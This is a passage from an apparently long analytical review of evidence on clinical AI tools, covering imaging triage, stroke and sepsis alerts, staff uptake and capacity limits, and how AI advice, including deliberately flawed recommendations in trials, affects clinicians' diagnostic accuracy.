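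|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged scans | 201 of 3,599 | 1,457 of 3,587 | 39 of 418 |
| Average wait, unflagged | 85 | 390 | 674 |
| Average wait, flagged | 72 | 352 | 70 |
| Median wait, unflagged | 16 | 298 | 326 |
| Median wait, flagged | 14 | 298 | 35 |

Flagged outpatient scans waited about ten hours less on average. Outpatient scans normally go to the back of the list, so an unexpected haemorrhage could go unseen for most of a day. The difference was not significant for emergency scans. Radiologists already opened half of those within about a quarter of an hour, which left little time to save. Inpatients had long waits but gained little, possibly because the software flagged 41% of their scans and priority helps less when so many scans have it.

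Ginat compared flagged scans with unflagged ones while the software was running, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. In the worked example, flagged scans wait 47 minutes less than unflagged ones but only 38 minutes less than they would have without the tool. The other nine minutes are the delay the tool adds to unflagged scans. The exaggeration is probably small for outpatients, because so few of their scans were flagged.

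A much more striking result comes from Sheba Medical Center in Israel. *The impact on clinical outcomes after 1 year of implementation* (Kotovich, Twig and colleagues, 2023) compared 289 emergency patients with brain haemorrhage in 2017, before the hospital had triage software, with 298 in 2019. It reported that the share who died within 30 days fell from 27.7% to 17.5%. Death rates for heart attack and ischaemic stroke, which the software did not look for, did not fall similarly.

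Faster reading is an unlikely explanation, because CT turnaround improved by only about an eighth, a change that could be due to chance. The software might instead have saved lives by helping radiologists notice small haemorrhages. The patients had also changed. The share taking anti-clotting drugs, which can make a haemorrhage worse, fell from 42% to 29%. The researchers adjusted for such differences and describe the result as a correlation.

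A bigger problem with the calculation is that Kotovich and colleagues left patients who died after day 30 out of the 30-day figure, although those patients had survived the 30 days. This removed 61 patients from the earlier group but only 23 from the later one, which the researchers had followed for a much shorter time. Counting everyone gives 63 deaths within 30 days among 289 patients in the earlier group (21.8%) and 48 among 298 in the later one (16.1%). Without adjustment for other differences, chance could plausibly explain a gap of that size.

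### Stroke

The best evidence that flagging speeds up treatment comes from stroke care. When a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, doctors can often remove it through a catheter (thrombectomy), but the benefit shrinks as time passes. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* reports a randomised trial at four stroke centres, which switched on detection software at different times. It compared 103 patients treated after the software was switched on with 140 treated before, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Thrombectomy started 11 minutes sooner with the software.

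Eleven minutes is less than the 13 hours that LungIMPACT saved on reports, but all of it came off the time to treatment. According to UTHealth Houston, whose researchers led the trial, the software sent alerts to the phones of clinicians and radiologists within moments of the scan. The stroke team could start preparing without waiting for a written report, and no one had to book a clinic appointment. Stroke centres aim to start the procedure within 90 minutes of a patient's arrival, so 11 minutes is a meaningful part of the total. If the conversion that Thompson and colleagues used holds here, saving that time would mean less disability for about three in every 100 treated patients.

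Less rigorous studies had similar results. In one, described in the review *Artificial intelligence in transitional care*, the time from arrival to the start of thrombectomy fell by 15 minutes after a network of hospitals adopted the software. Transfers from smaller hospitals to the main stroke centre became 37 minutes faster, perhaps because an alert can reach both hospitals at once. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also reports faster treatment, among 222 patients at a single centre. That centre introduced the software in July 2020, so the comparison spans the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. One of the paper's authors works for the vendor.

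The treatment-time trial included only patients who had a thrombectomy, so it could not show whether the alerts helped more people get one. In a randomised trial at several centres, the software did not significantly change the share of patients with a blocked large artery who had the procedure (Sheth, 2023, *Effect Of Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection On Endovascular Therapy Treatment Rate*). The alerts seem mainly to have brought treatment forward for people who would have received it anyway.

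## Whether staff use the output and can act on it

Even an accurate and timely output helps a patient only if someone sees it, believes it and responds effectively. The stroke alerts reached a team that could start preparing at once, but in LungIMPACT patients waited just as long for a CT scan despite the faster reports. A hospital can estimate how much a tool could achieve by following its output through each of these steps.

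### From output to outcome

Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients with sepsis a year, 100 of whom die, and then introduces an alert. The rates below are invented but plausible, and each applies only to the patients remaining after the previous step.

| Step | Share who get through | Patients left |
|---|---|---|
| The tool flags the patient | 80% | 800 |
| Staff see the alert in time | 70% | 560 |
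| They accept it | 60% | 336 |
| They treat the patient sooner because of it | 50% | 168 |
| Earlier treatment prevents a death | 5% | 8 |

A tool with 80% sensitivity therefore prevents about eight of the 100 deaths. A tool with 100% sensitivity would prevent between ten and eleven. The hospital would prevent as many deaths by keeping its current tool and getting staff to see 90% of the alerts in time.

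Rates taken from different groups of patients can be misleading. Doctors might accept 60% of alerts, but mostly for patients they were about to treat anyway, so the share of patients treated sooner because of the alert would be close to zero. The first Epic Sepsis Model often flagged patients whom doctors were already testing or treating.

Small effects are also hard to detect. A trial would need about 20,000 patients with sepsis in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming a fall in deaths from 10% to 9.2%.

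### SHAKED

Rambam Health Care Campus in Haifa, Israel, uses SHAKED, a system built on several large language models, to suggest diagnoses and treatments for emergency patients. An early-stage trial in *Nature Medicine* compared two parallel emergency units, one with SHAKED and one without, over four weeks and 1,138 patients. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. Length of stay was 4.9 hours in both units.

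Doctors' use of SHAKED fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Each extra hour on shift cut the odds of a doctor opening it by 28%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a doctor with a 60% chance of opening SHAKED at the start of a shift would have a 29% chance after four hours and a 10% chance after eight.

Yesil blames fatigue, which is a reasonable guess for the decline within shifts but doesn't explain the decline over the four weeks, unless shifts were getting longer. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have found that they seldom learned anything new from appropriate suggestions. The odds of use were about three times as high for radiology consultations, so doctors hadn't rejected the system altogether.

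Four weeks is long enough to learn whether doctors open a tool and whether its output is often wrong, but too short to establish that the tool is safe. If half the patients were in the SHAKED unit, the absence of adverse events there rules out only rates above about one in 190, and doctors did not use the tool for many of those patients. A score of 99 out of 100 is also compatible with a true rate as low as about 95%.

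The identical lengths of stay are weak evidence that SHAKED makes no difference. If it saved 30 minutes whenever doctors used it, and they used it for half their patients, the unit's average would fall by only 15 minutes. A trial of this size could easily miss that. The two units may also have differed in staffing or in how ill their patients were. Adding more patients would not fix that, but swapping the tool between the units every week or two would have helped.

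Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with SHAKED, but the difference was not significant. The reported P value implies a range from about 20 minutes shorter to one minute longer. In Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026), SHAKED's developers credit it with cutting the time to admit patients by an hour and the wait for specialist consultations by 25 minutes. Those figures may cover different months and measure different intervals from the trial's. The trial deserves more weight because it included a unit that worked without the tool over the same four weeks.

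### Alert fatigue

Clinicians also used one tool less over time even though it made their work feel easier. Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) describes a randomised trial of Epic's AI chart summaries among 284 outpatient clinicians. The summaries reduced clinicians' reported workload and burnout but saved only 1.2 seconds per charting session, and 57% of users raised concerns about inaccuracies or other limitations. Clinicians interacted with 21.5% of the summaries in the first month and 10.5% in the third, when 66% of clinicians still counted as active users. A hospital that tracks only how many staff use a tool could therefore miss that they ignore about 90% of its outputs.

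When staff ignore alerts, the usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which they get used to dismissing warnings because so many are false or tell them nothing new. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts in 2023. Dismissing alerts can be sensible. If one alert in eight is right, and half of the correct ones concern patients whom a doctor is already treating, a nurse who checks every alert learns something useful one time in 16.

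Nurses at UC San Diego Health responded very differently to COMPOSER, a sepsis model introduced in two emergency departments. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 1.65 alerts per nurse per month. Nurses closed only 5.9% of them without choosing a response. The model reduces false alarms by withholding a prediction when a patient's data differ too much from its training data. The team had also surveyed nurses before the launch and changed the alert based on their comments.

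Nurses can answer an alert with one click, and their answer doesn't show whether the patient was treated. They answered slightly more than half of the alerts by saying they would notify a doctor immediately. These patients got antibiotics sooner than patients whose alerts nurses closed without answering. But nurses were probably quickest to call a doctor about patients who were obviously ill, and those patients might have been treated quickly without an alert.

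### When a team can see only ten patients

Staff may be willing to act on a tool's output but too few to see every patient it flags. Suppose a hospital has 500 inpatients, 20 of whom will deteriorate today. The tool flags 50 patients, including 15 of the 20, but the outreach team can visit only ten.

Net benefit, which counts true positives and subtracts a penalty for each false alarm, normally assumes that staff can act on every flag. In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023) instead calculate the realised net benefit, which is the net benefit left when staff lack the resources to act on every flag. In one example, a visit is worthwhile if the patient's risk is at least 10%, so each false alarm subtracts one ninth of what a true positive adds.

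| Whom the team visits | Deteriorating patients visited | Net benefit per 1,000 inpatients |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 flagged patients, if it had the staff | 15 | 22.2 |
| The ten with the highest scores | 6 | 11.1 |
| The first ten to set off an alert | 3 | 4.4 |
| The first ten, after the hospital lowers the threshold | 1.8 | 1.8 |

In the last row, the tool flags 100 patients, including 18 of the 20 who are deteriorating. Lowering the threshold has raised its sensitivity from 75% to 90%, but the team finds fewer deteriorating patients because it spends more of its ten visits on false alarms. If the team worked from the highest score down, the lower threshold would make no difference, because the team would visit the same ten patients.

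A hospital can sometimes add capacity, but false alarms that use it do more harm. In one case that Singh and colleagues examine, an intensive care unit has three free beds, and the hospital can convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk. Conversion recovers some of the lost benefit, but each false alarm then takes a bed from surgery. In the outreach example, a second team might be worth calling in only for patients with at least a 25% risk, which raises the weight of a false alarm to a third of that of a true positive. The second team adds 4.0 to the net benefit of 11.1 if four of the next ten patients on the list are deteriorating, but reduces the total if only two are.

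A hospital can calculate all this with scores from a silent trial and a realistic count of free beds or visits, before it shows staff any alerts.

When capacity is fixed, a model that ranks patients more accurately is worth paying for. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* compared how two models that predict which patients will return to hospital would help a clinician with limited time. The model that used laboratory results had an AUC of 0.85, and the one without them had an AUC of 0.73. The clinician saw about as many patients with either model, but the more accurate one identified many more who would have returned, and the expected savings were higher.

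The simulation assumed that a visit prevents a fixed share of readmissions. In practice, visits do not always help the highest-risk patients most. A patient with a 90% risk may be beyond help or already have a doctor at the bedside, while a visit to a patient with a 30% risk could change the treatment.

### Who waits when a tool finds more

When staff respond to a false alarm, they have less time for other patients. As with triage software, a study that looks only at patients with the target disease will miss this effect. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how COMPOSER affected patients without sepsis, including any who received unnecessary antibiotics.

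Extra findings can also lead to more follow-up appointments than a clinic can provide. At the seven US mammography facilities that adopted computer-aided detection, recalls rose from 10.1 to 13.2 per 100 women. The researchers did not measure the wait for follow-up, but an increase this large could create a long one. A clinic that reads 10,000 mammograms a year would recall 1,010 women at the old rate and 1,320 at the new one. With 20 follow-up appointments a week, or 1,040 a year, it could see everyone recalled at the old rate. After a year at the new rate, 280 women would be waiting, and a newly recalled woman would wait 14 weeks. The delay would also affect women with cancer, including those whose cancer the radiologist would have found without the software.

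The hospital can shorten the queue by adding appointments, raising the tool's threshold or seeing the most suspicious cases first. The cost of the extra appointments is part of the cost of the tool.

### TREWS and COMPOSER

Hospitals have reported fewer deaths after introducing sepsis alerts, but few studies measure this. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies of alerts in emergency care and found that only three had examined the alerts' effect on real patients.

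The largest was a 2022 study of TREWS, a Johns Hopkins University system that monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, the main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS flagged before they received antibiotics. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports that mortality was 18.7% lower in relative terms when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did.

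TREWS flagged every patient in that comparison, so the study compared quick responses with slow ones and had no group treated without the tool. A slow response may mean that the team was overwhelmed, which could harm patients with or without an alert. The researchers adjusted for many differences between patients, but hospital records contain little information about how stretched staff were on a given night. Some hospitals also already had a sepsis alert before TREWS. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a 285-bed hospital where TREWS replaced a rule-based pop-up. The study therefore does not fully support the headline of HospiMedica's *FDA-Cleared AI System Detects Sepsis Earlier and Reduces Mortality* (2026).

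Boussina and colleagues evaluated COMPOSER by comparing 1,152 patients with sepsis in the five months after launch with 5,065 from the 23 months before. In-hospital mortality fell from 10.3% to 9.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. But a statistical model that allowed for season, patient numbers, severity, COVID-19 and other factors predicted that 11.4% would have died without the alerts. The reported benefit is the difference between 11.4% and 9.5%, which is 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 lives. More than half of it, 1.1 points, comes from the model's prediction being higher than the mortality observed before launch.

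Saving 22 lives looks like a lot for the number of alerts. The departments had about 1,120 alerts in those five months. In earlier tests at the same threshold, about one in five alerts was right, which would mean roughly 225 patients with sepsis. At the predicted death rate, about 26 of them would have died, so saving 22 lives would have meant preventing most of those deaths. The alerts may have been right more often in live use, or have picked out sicker patients. The researchers also suggest that the project may have made staff more aware of sepsis in general, which a training campaign might also do.

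As with version 2 of Epic's model, the alerts could also have changed who counted as having sepsis, because the definition required a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics. The departments recorded 7.2 patients a day who met this definition before the launch and 7.9 after. If the extra patients were mild cases, the death rate would fall even if the alerts saved no one. Severity scores did not change, which is evidence against this explanation. But deaths per day did not fall (0.74 before, 0.75 after), although the later period was mostly winter, when sepsis tends to be deadlier.

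Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. Both switched on the alerts at the same time, so neither could serve as a control for the other. A control can matter a lot, as it did for CHARTwatch, the early warning system in Toronto. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* reports that CHARTwatch's before-and-after result was favourable, but that the estimate became imprecise and compatible with no effect once the researchers compared the change with that on wards without alerts.

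In a newer study, alerts went straight to rapid response teams, whose job is to act on them. The death rate among high-risk patients at 11 New Jersey hospitals fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, according to Perry (2026), in *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*. The odds of death fell by about 24% before adjustment for risk and 18% after, so part of the drop came from differences between the patients.

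### Randomised trials of alerts

Randomised trials have had mixed results. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that in a Thai hospital, 68.4% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour when staff had a machine-learning alert, compared with 60.1% without it. The median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 minutes to 46, because most patients were already getting them quickly.

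MetroHealth's trial of the first Epic Sepsis Model, with 598 emergency patients, found a larger gain. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent 1.6 more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. The model had predicted poorly elsewhere, but MetroHealth also sent the alerts to pharmacists, who could help get antibiotics to patients. The trial can't show how much of the gain came from the pharmacists and how much from the model.

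Alerts for other kinds of risk can work too. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients in which software read heart tracings and warned physicians about patients at high risk of dying. The trial met its primary outcome.

Staff can also like an alert that doesn't measurably change care. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) tested a model that predicts septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by sepsis, at four children's emergency departments. The departments switched it on at different times (a stepped-wedge trial). Alerts were infrequent, staff found them valuable and unobtrusive, and the departments were still using them six months later. Yet 39.0% of children with suspected sepsis received antibiotics and fluids within an hour when the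 alerts were on, and 38.9% did when they were off.

That hour started when staff first suspected sepsis. An alert that made them suspect it sooner would also have started the hour sooner, so this measure could miss a real gain. Progression to shock, a measure without this problem, also did not differ significantly. But the analysis included only 1,331 children, and its confidence interval runs from about half to two and a half times the odds of shock.

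## How AI advice changes clinicians' judgment

Whether an AI tool makes clinicians more accurate depends on how often good advice leads them to correct a wrong diagnosis and how often bad advice leads them to abandon a right one.

### When the pair does worse than either alone

Suppose a clinician gets 85% of cases right and an AI tool gets 90% right. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the tool is no more likely to fail on the cases the clinician finds hard. Out of 1,000 cases:

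| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 765 | 85 |
| Clinician wrong | 135 | 15 |

The advice matters most in the 220 cases that only one of them gets right. The clinician will adopt some of the AI's correct answers and keep some of their own:

assisted accuracy = share both get right + (adoption rate × share only the AI gets right) + (keeping rate × share only the clinician gets right)

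If the clinician adopts 40% of the answers that only the AI got right, and keeps 30% of those that only they got right, the result is:

0.765 + 0.4 × 0.135 + 0.3 × 0.085 = 0.8445

With AI advice, the clinician gained 54 correct answers but lost about 60, leaving accuracy at about 84.5%. This is lower than the accuracy of the clinician alone or the AI alone. Other rates give very different results.

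| Adoption rate | Keeping rate | Assisted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (ignores the AI) | 100% | 85.0% |
| 100% (always follows it) | 0% | 90.0% |
| 40% | 30% | 84.5% |
| 50% | 30% | 85.8% |
| 85% | 30% | 90.5% |
| 80% | 80% | 94.1% |

If the clinician keeps 30% of their own correct answers, they need to adopt more than 44% of the AI's correct answers to beat their unassisted score, and more than 81% to beat the AI. If they adopt 40% of the AI's correct answers, they need to keep more than 36% of their own correct answers to beat their unassisted score, and more than 95% to beat the AI.

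A clinician would need unusually poor judgment to score 84.5%. They would have to accept the AI's answer in 70% of the disagreements where the AI is wrong, but in only 40% of those where it is right. Tossing a coin to settle every disagreement would give a score of 87.5%. A clinician using the AI can still do worse than either would alone if the AI's errors look plausible and the clinician is confident when wrong.

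In practice, a blurred scan is hard for both the clinician and the AI, so their errors tend to coincide. If both were wrong in 60 of the 1,000 cases instead of 15, the best possible assisted score would drop from 98.5% to 94%. There would also be fewer disagreements to resolve wrongly, and the same rates of 40% and 30% would give an assisted score of 85.8%.

A hospital can measure both rates if it records the clinician's answer before showing the advice and the final answer afterwards. Schemmer and colleagues call these rates relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, in definitions reproduced in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024). Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish over-reliance (accepting incorrect advice) from under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). A high rate of agreement with the tool can hide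 either, so counting agreement can't replace measuring both rates. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, but 20 of them used novices, so most of this research is weak evidence about doctors.

The formula also simplifies what doctors do by assuming that they never change an answer that matches the AI's, and never find the right answer when they and the AI both started out wrong. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) object to treating advice as something clinicians either accept or reject. A doctor may use part of a recommendation, and even an incorrect diagnosis from the AI might prompt a test or an early follow-up that helps the patient.

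### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias can be very strong in the laboratory. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

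| Radiologists | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. A hospital would be unlikely to buy a tool that failed on 30% of mammograms, and the study compared good suggestions with bad ones, so it does not show how the readers would have done without any. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include an unaided baseline, and wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy significantly below it.

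Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 physicians who took part had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional resources. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

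Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received the originals. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians given the flawed recommendations made the correct first-choice diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for those given the originals.

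Only half of the cases contained errors. If scores on the other half were unaffected, the raw gap of 11.6 points means an average loss of about 23 points per flawed case. A tool that was wrong in one case in ten would then lower scores by about 2.3 points overall, compared with a tool that was never wrong. The drop could be larger, because doctors may check less carefully when errors are rare.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected in *NEJM AI* that any wrong information could have a similar effect. The objection seems fair, since a doctor may also follow a mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter, and the trial had no group that received the same errors from a colleague. But it is more about what to call the effect than whether the effect harms patients. It gives hospitals a reason to compare how often the tool is wrong with how often their doctors' current sources are. Unlike a referral letter,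 one faulty model can also give the same bad advice to every doctor in a hospital.

A bigger limitation for comparing AI with current care is that no physician in the trial worked without AI. The trial measures how much worse physicians did with bad advice than with good advice, so it can't show whether bad advice made them do worse than they would under current care. If the same physicians would have scored 70% with their usual resources, even the group with planted errors did slightly better than current care, but if they would have scored 80%, that group did worse.

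A doctor's agreement with an AI's wrong suggestion also doesn't by itself show automation bias, because doctors often make the same mistake without seeing the suggestion. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but in about half of them the doctor couldn't see its suggestions. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its error 55.8% of the time with the suggestions visible and 38.8% with them hidden. Seeing the suggestions therefore accounts for at most the 17-point difference, which was not statistically significant.

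### Warning cues

If doctors can't tell good advice from bad, software might be able to warn them. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* with 72 physicians trained in AI. All of them saw ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations for six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

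Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half the 14-point loss in the earlier trial, although the physicians and the model were different. Because these physicians got both cues together, the trial doesn't show whether the traffic light would work without the benchmark figure.

Planted errors probably make this approach look better than it is. The researchers changed the recommendation themselves, so three independent models had a good chance of detecting the error. When a model makes its own mistake, other models may get the same case wrong, and the light would then be green. The cues could also do harm by casting doubt on correct advice. A hospital that tries them should count how many correct recommendations get a red light, as well as how many wrong ones do.

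### Discounting correct advice

Doctors can also underuse a good tool. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) paid 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI model's probabilities, and whether they saw the patient's history, vital signs and laboratory results. In some versions of the experiment, each radiologist read the same X-ray with and without AI, at least two weeks apart.

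The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average accuracy, while seeing the patient's history did. Radiologists moved their estimates towards the model's predictions, so they had not simply ignored them. The predictions improved radiologists' accuracy when the prediction was confident or the radiologist was unsure, and reduced it when the prediction was uncertain or the radiologist was confident.

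Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, an error the researchers call automation neglect. The radiologists also treated the prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had read.

A made-up example shows how these mistakes interact. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that multiplies the odds by six. This makes them 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. The AI also reports 40%.

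| What the AI has seen | Correct probability | If treated as independent, full weight | If treated as independent, half weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same shadow | 40% | 80% | 62% |
| Separate evidence, equally strong | 80% | 80% | 62% |

In the first row, the AI adds no new information, so the radiologist should stay at 40%. Counting the shadow twice raises the estimate to 80%, or to 62% with half weight on the AI. In the second row, the AI does add new information, and giving it half weight wastes part of it. Agarwal and colleagues prove that too little weight alone can never make AI assistance harmful on average, so harm requires double counting.

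Telling radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore backfire. In the first row of the example, more trust moves the estimate further from the truth. The researchers calculate that most cases are best left to the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI. A hospital that can't let the AI decide by itself might still benefit from hiding the AI's less confident predictions, which made radiologists perform worse.

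"Accurate" here means close to the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, since most of the conditions have no definitive test. Although the model dates from 2019 and gave only probabilities, the result is strong evidence that an accurate tool does not always help an expert who uses it. It also fits Khosravi and Huo's reanalysis, in which assisted clinicians scored lower than the model alone in all six settings.

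### What the control group may use

Doctors normally look things up, so a trial that compares AI with no help at all will usually make the AI look good. ALLIANCE, which Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues posted as a preprint in August 2026, avoided this by letting its control group use any resources except language models, according to the trial's registration, as listed by Syfrah. It randomly assigned 82 physicians in Germany and Norway to diagnose three published rheumatology cases with or without Prof. Valmed, a language-model system certified for medical use in the European Union.

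The results come from MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) and Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026).

| | Prof. Valmed | Usual tools |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct, before using any tool | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| First diagnosis correct, afterwards | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Correct diagnosis among up to three, afterwards | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

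Only the difference in time was statistically significant. The control group made the same gain in accuracy using ordinary search tools. Without that group, the researchers would have seen accuracy rise by 11 points and might have credited the AI. If they had barred the control group from looking anything up, its accuracy would presumably have stayed near 23%, and the AI would have appeared to add about ten points.

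Halving the time per case could still be worthwhile if accuracy doesn't suffer, but the trial is too small to establish that it doesn't. Each group gave about 120 answers, so the difference in accuracy has a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points, much wider than any sensible non-inferiority margin. The trial also covered only three rare diseases, which is a narrow sample, and only about a quarter of the participants were rheumatologists.

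The system alone got 33.3% of first diagnoses right, the same as the physicians who used it. An exploratory analysis found substantial over-reliance and little under-reliance, the reverse of what Agarwal and colleagues found among radiologists. One possible reason is that most of the ALLIANCE doctors were working outside their own specialty and had less knowledge to check the advice against. Their confidence also rose more than their accuracy. Before using the system, they gave their diagnoses an average probability of 39%, but only 22% were right. Afterwards, the average probability was 57%, and 33% were right. Doctors in the control group were also overconfident.

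In the Spanish simulation, by contrast, doctors without the assistant couldn't consult anything. Their three suggestions included the correct diagnosis in 62.3% of consultations, compared with 74.6% with the assistant. Cusacovich and colleagues say that their comparison does not represent usual care. The paper also lists the assistant's maker among the authors' affiliations. Given the ALLIANCE results, it is hard to know how much of the 12-point gain would remain if doctors without the assistant could use a reference book.

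*Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025), a trial from the same research group, found that students with a language model were significantly more accurate than students with conventional resources, and also more accurate than the model alone. But students with the model took 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 for those with conventional resources. They may have gained because they spent longer questioning the output, although they were also less experienced than participants in the group's other trial and used a different system.

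### Whether explanations help

Developers often add an explanation to the AI's answer so that doctors can judge whether to believe it. But a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer could lead doctors to accept it. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested explainable AI with both laypeople and doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*.

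In the first experiment, 623 laypeople each judged whether the marks in 12 photographs were melanoma or harmless moles. The AI classified ten of the 12 correctly. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence, while others also saw a written explanation from a language model. The table shows the change in participants' accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the AI's output.

| | Prediction only | With written explanation |
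|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | +8.6 | +13.4 |
| When the AI was wrong | −14.6 | −21.1 |
| Overall | +4.8 | +7.7 |

People followed the AI more when it gave reasons, whether or not it was right. Explanations still improved results overall because the AI was right 83% of the time. On these figures, the advantage would disappear if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time (where *p* × 4.8 = (1 − *p*) × 6.5), assuming people trusted it just as much. This matters for unusual patients, for whom a tool may be far less accurate than it is on average.

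In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors did a harder task, naming the skin disease in each photograph. Their accuracy was 11.5% without AI. It rose by 25.8 percentage points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with a written explanation added, but the difference between these gains could be due to chance. Wrong predictions hardly affected the doctors' accuracy, and the researchers conclude that doctors can resist AI errors.

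The low starting accuracy undermines that conclusion, because doctors who are right 11.5% of the time have very few correct answers to lose. Each doctor saw about 2.5 wrong predictions, so at their average accuracy, there were only about 44 cases in the whole experiment where a doctor could have given up a correct answer because of the AI. The study therefore provides little evidence about the keeping rate in the formula. The idea that expertise protects people has better support, because medical students doing the same task relied on the AI more than the doctors did.

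Written explanations did help doctors judge how likely they were to be right. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with the explanations and 0.08 without AI. In practice, a doctor who recognises that a diagnosis is uncertain can refer the patient to a dermatologist, which the experiment did not allow.

Radiologists gained more from explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The study randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output.

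| Output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI (points) | Radiologist gave the same diagnosis when GPT-4 was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% (first on list) | +2.5 | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 | 30% |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Radiologists matched GPT-4's mistakes about as often with the reasoning as with a bare diagnosis (last column), which gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' view that the reasoning helped radiologists spot errors. GPT-4 was also more accurate when asked to reason step by step, so the radiologists who saw its reasoning received better advice. The format kept its advantage in an analysis that adjusted for this, but the advantage was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at cases where all three outputs were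 equally right or equally wrong.

The list of five is the more worrying result. When the top suggestion was wrong, radiologists gave the same answer in most cases. Some would have made the same mistake anyway, as the Spanish doctors did, and GPT-4 did not fail on the same cases in every format. Still, radiologists' answers matched a wrong top suggestion more than twice as often as with the other formats. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, which discourages people from thinking of a sixth possibility.

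### Advice before or after the clinician's own answer

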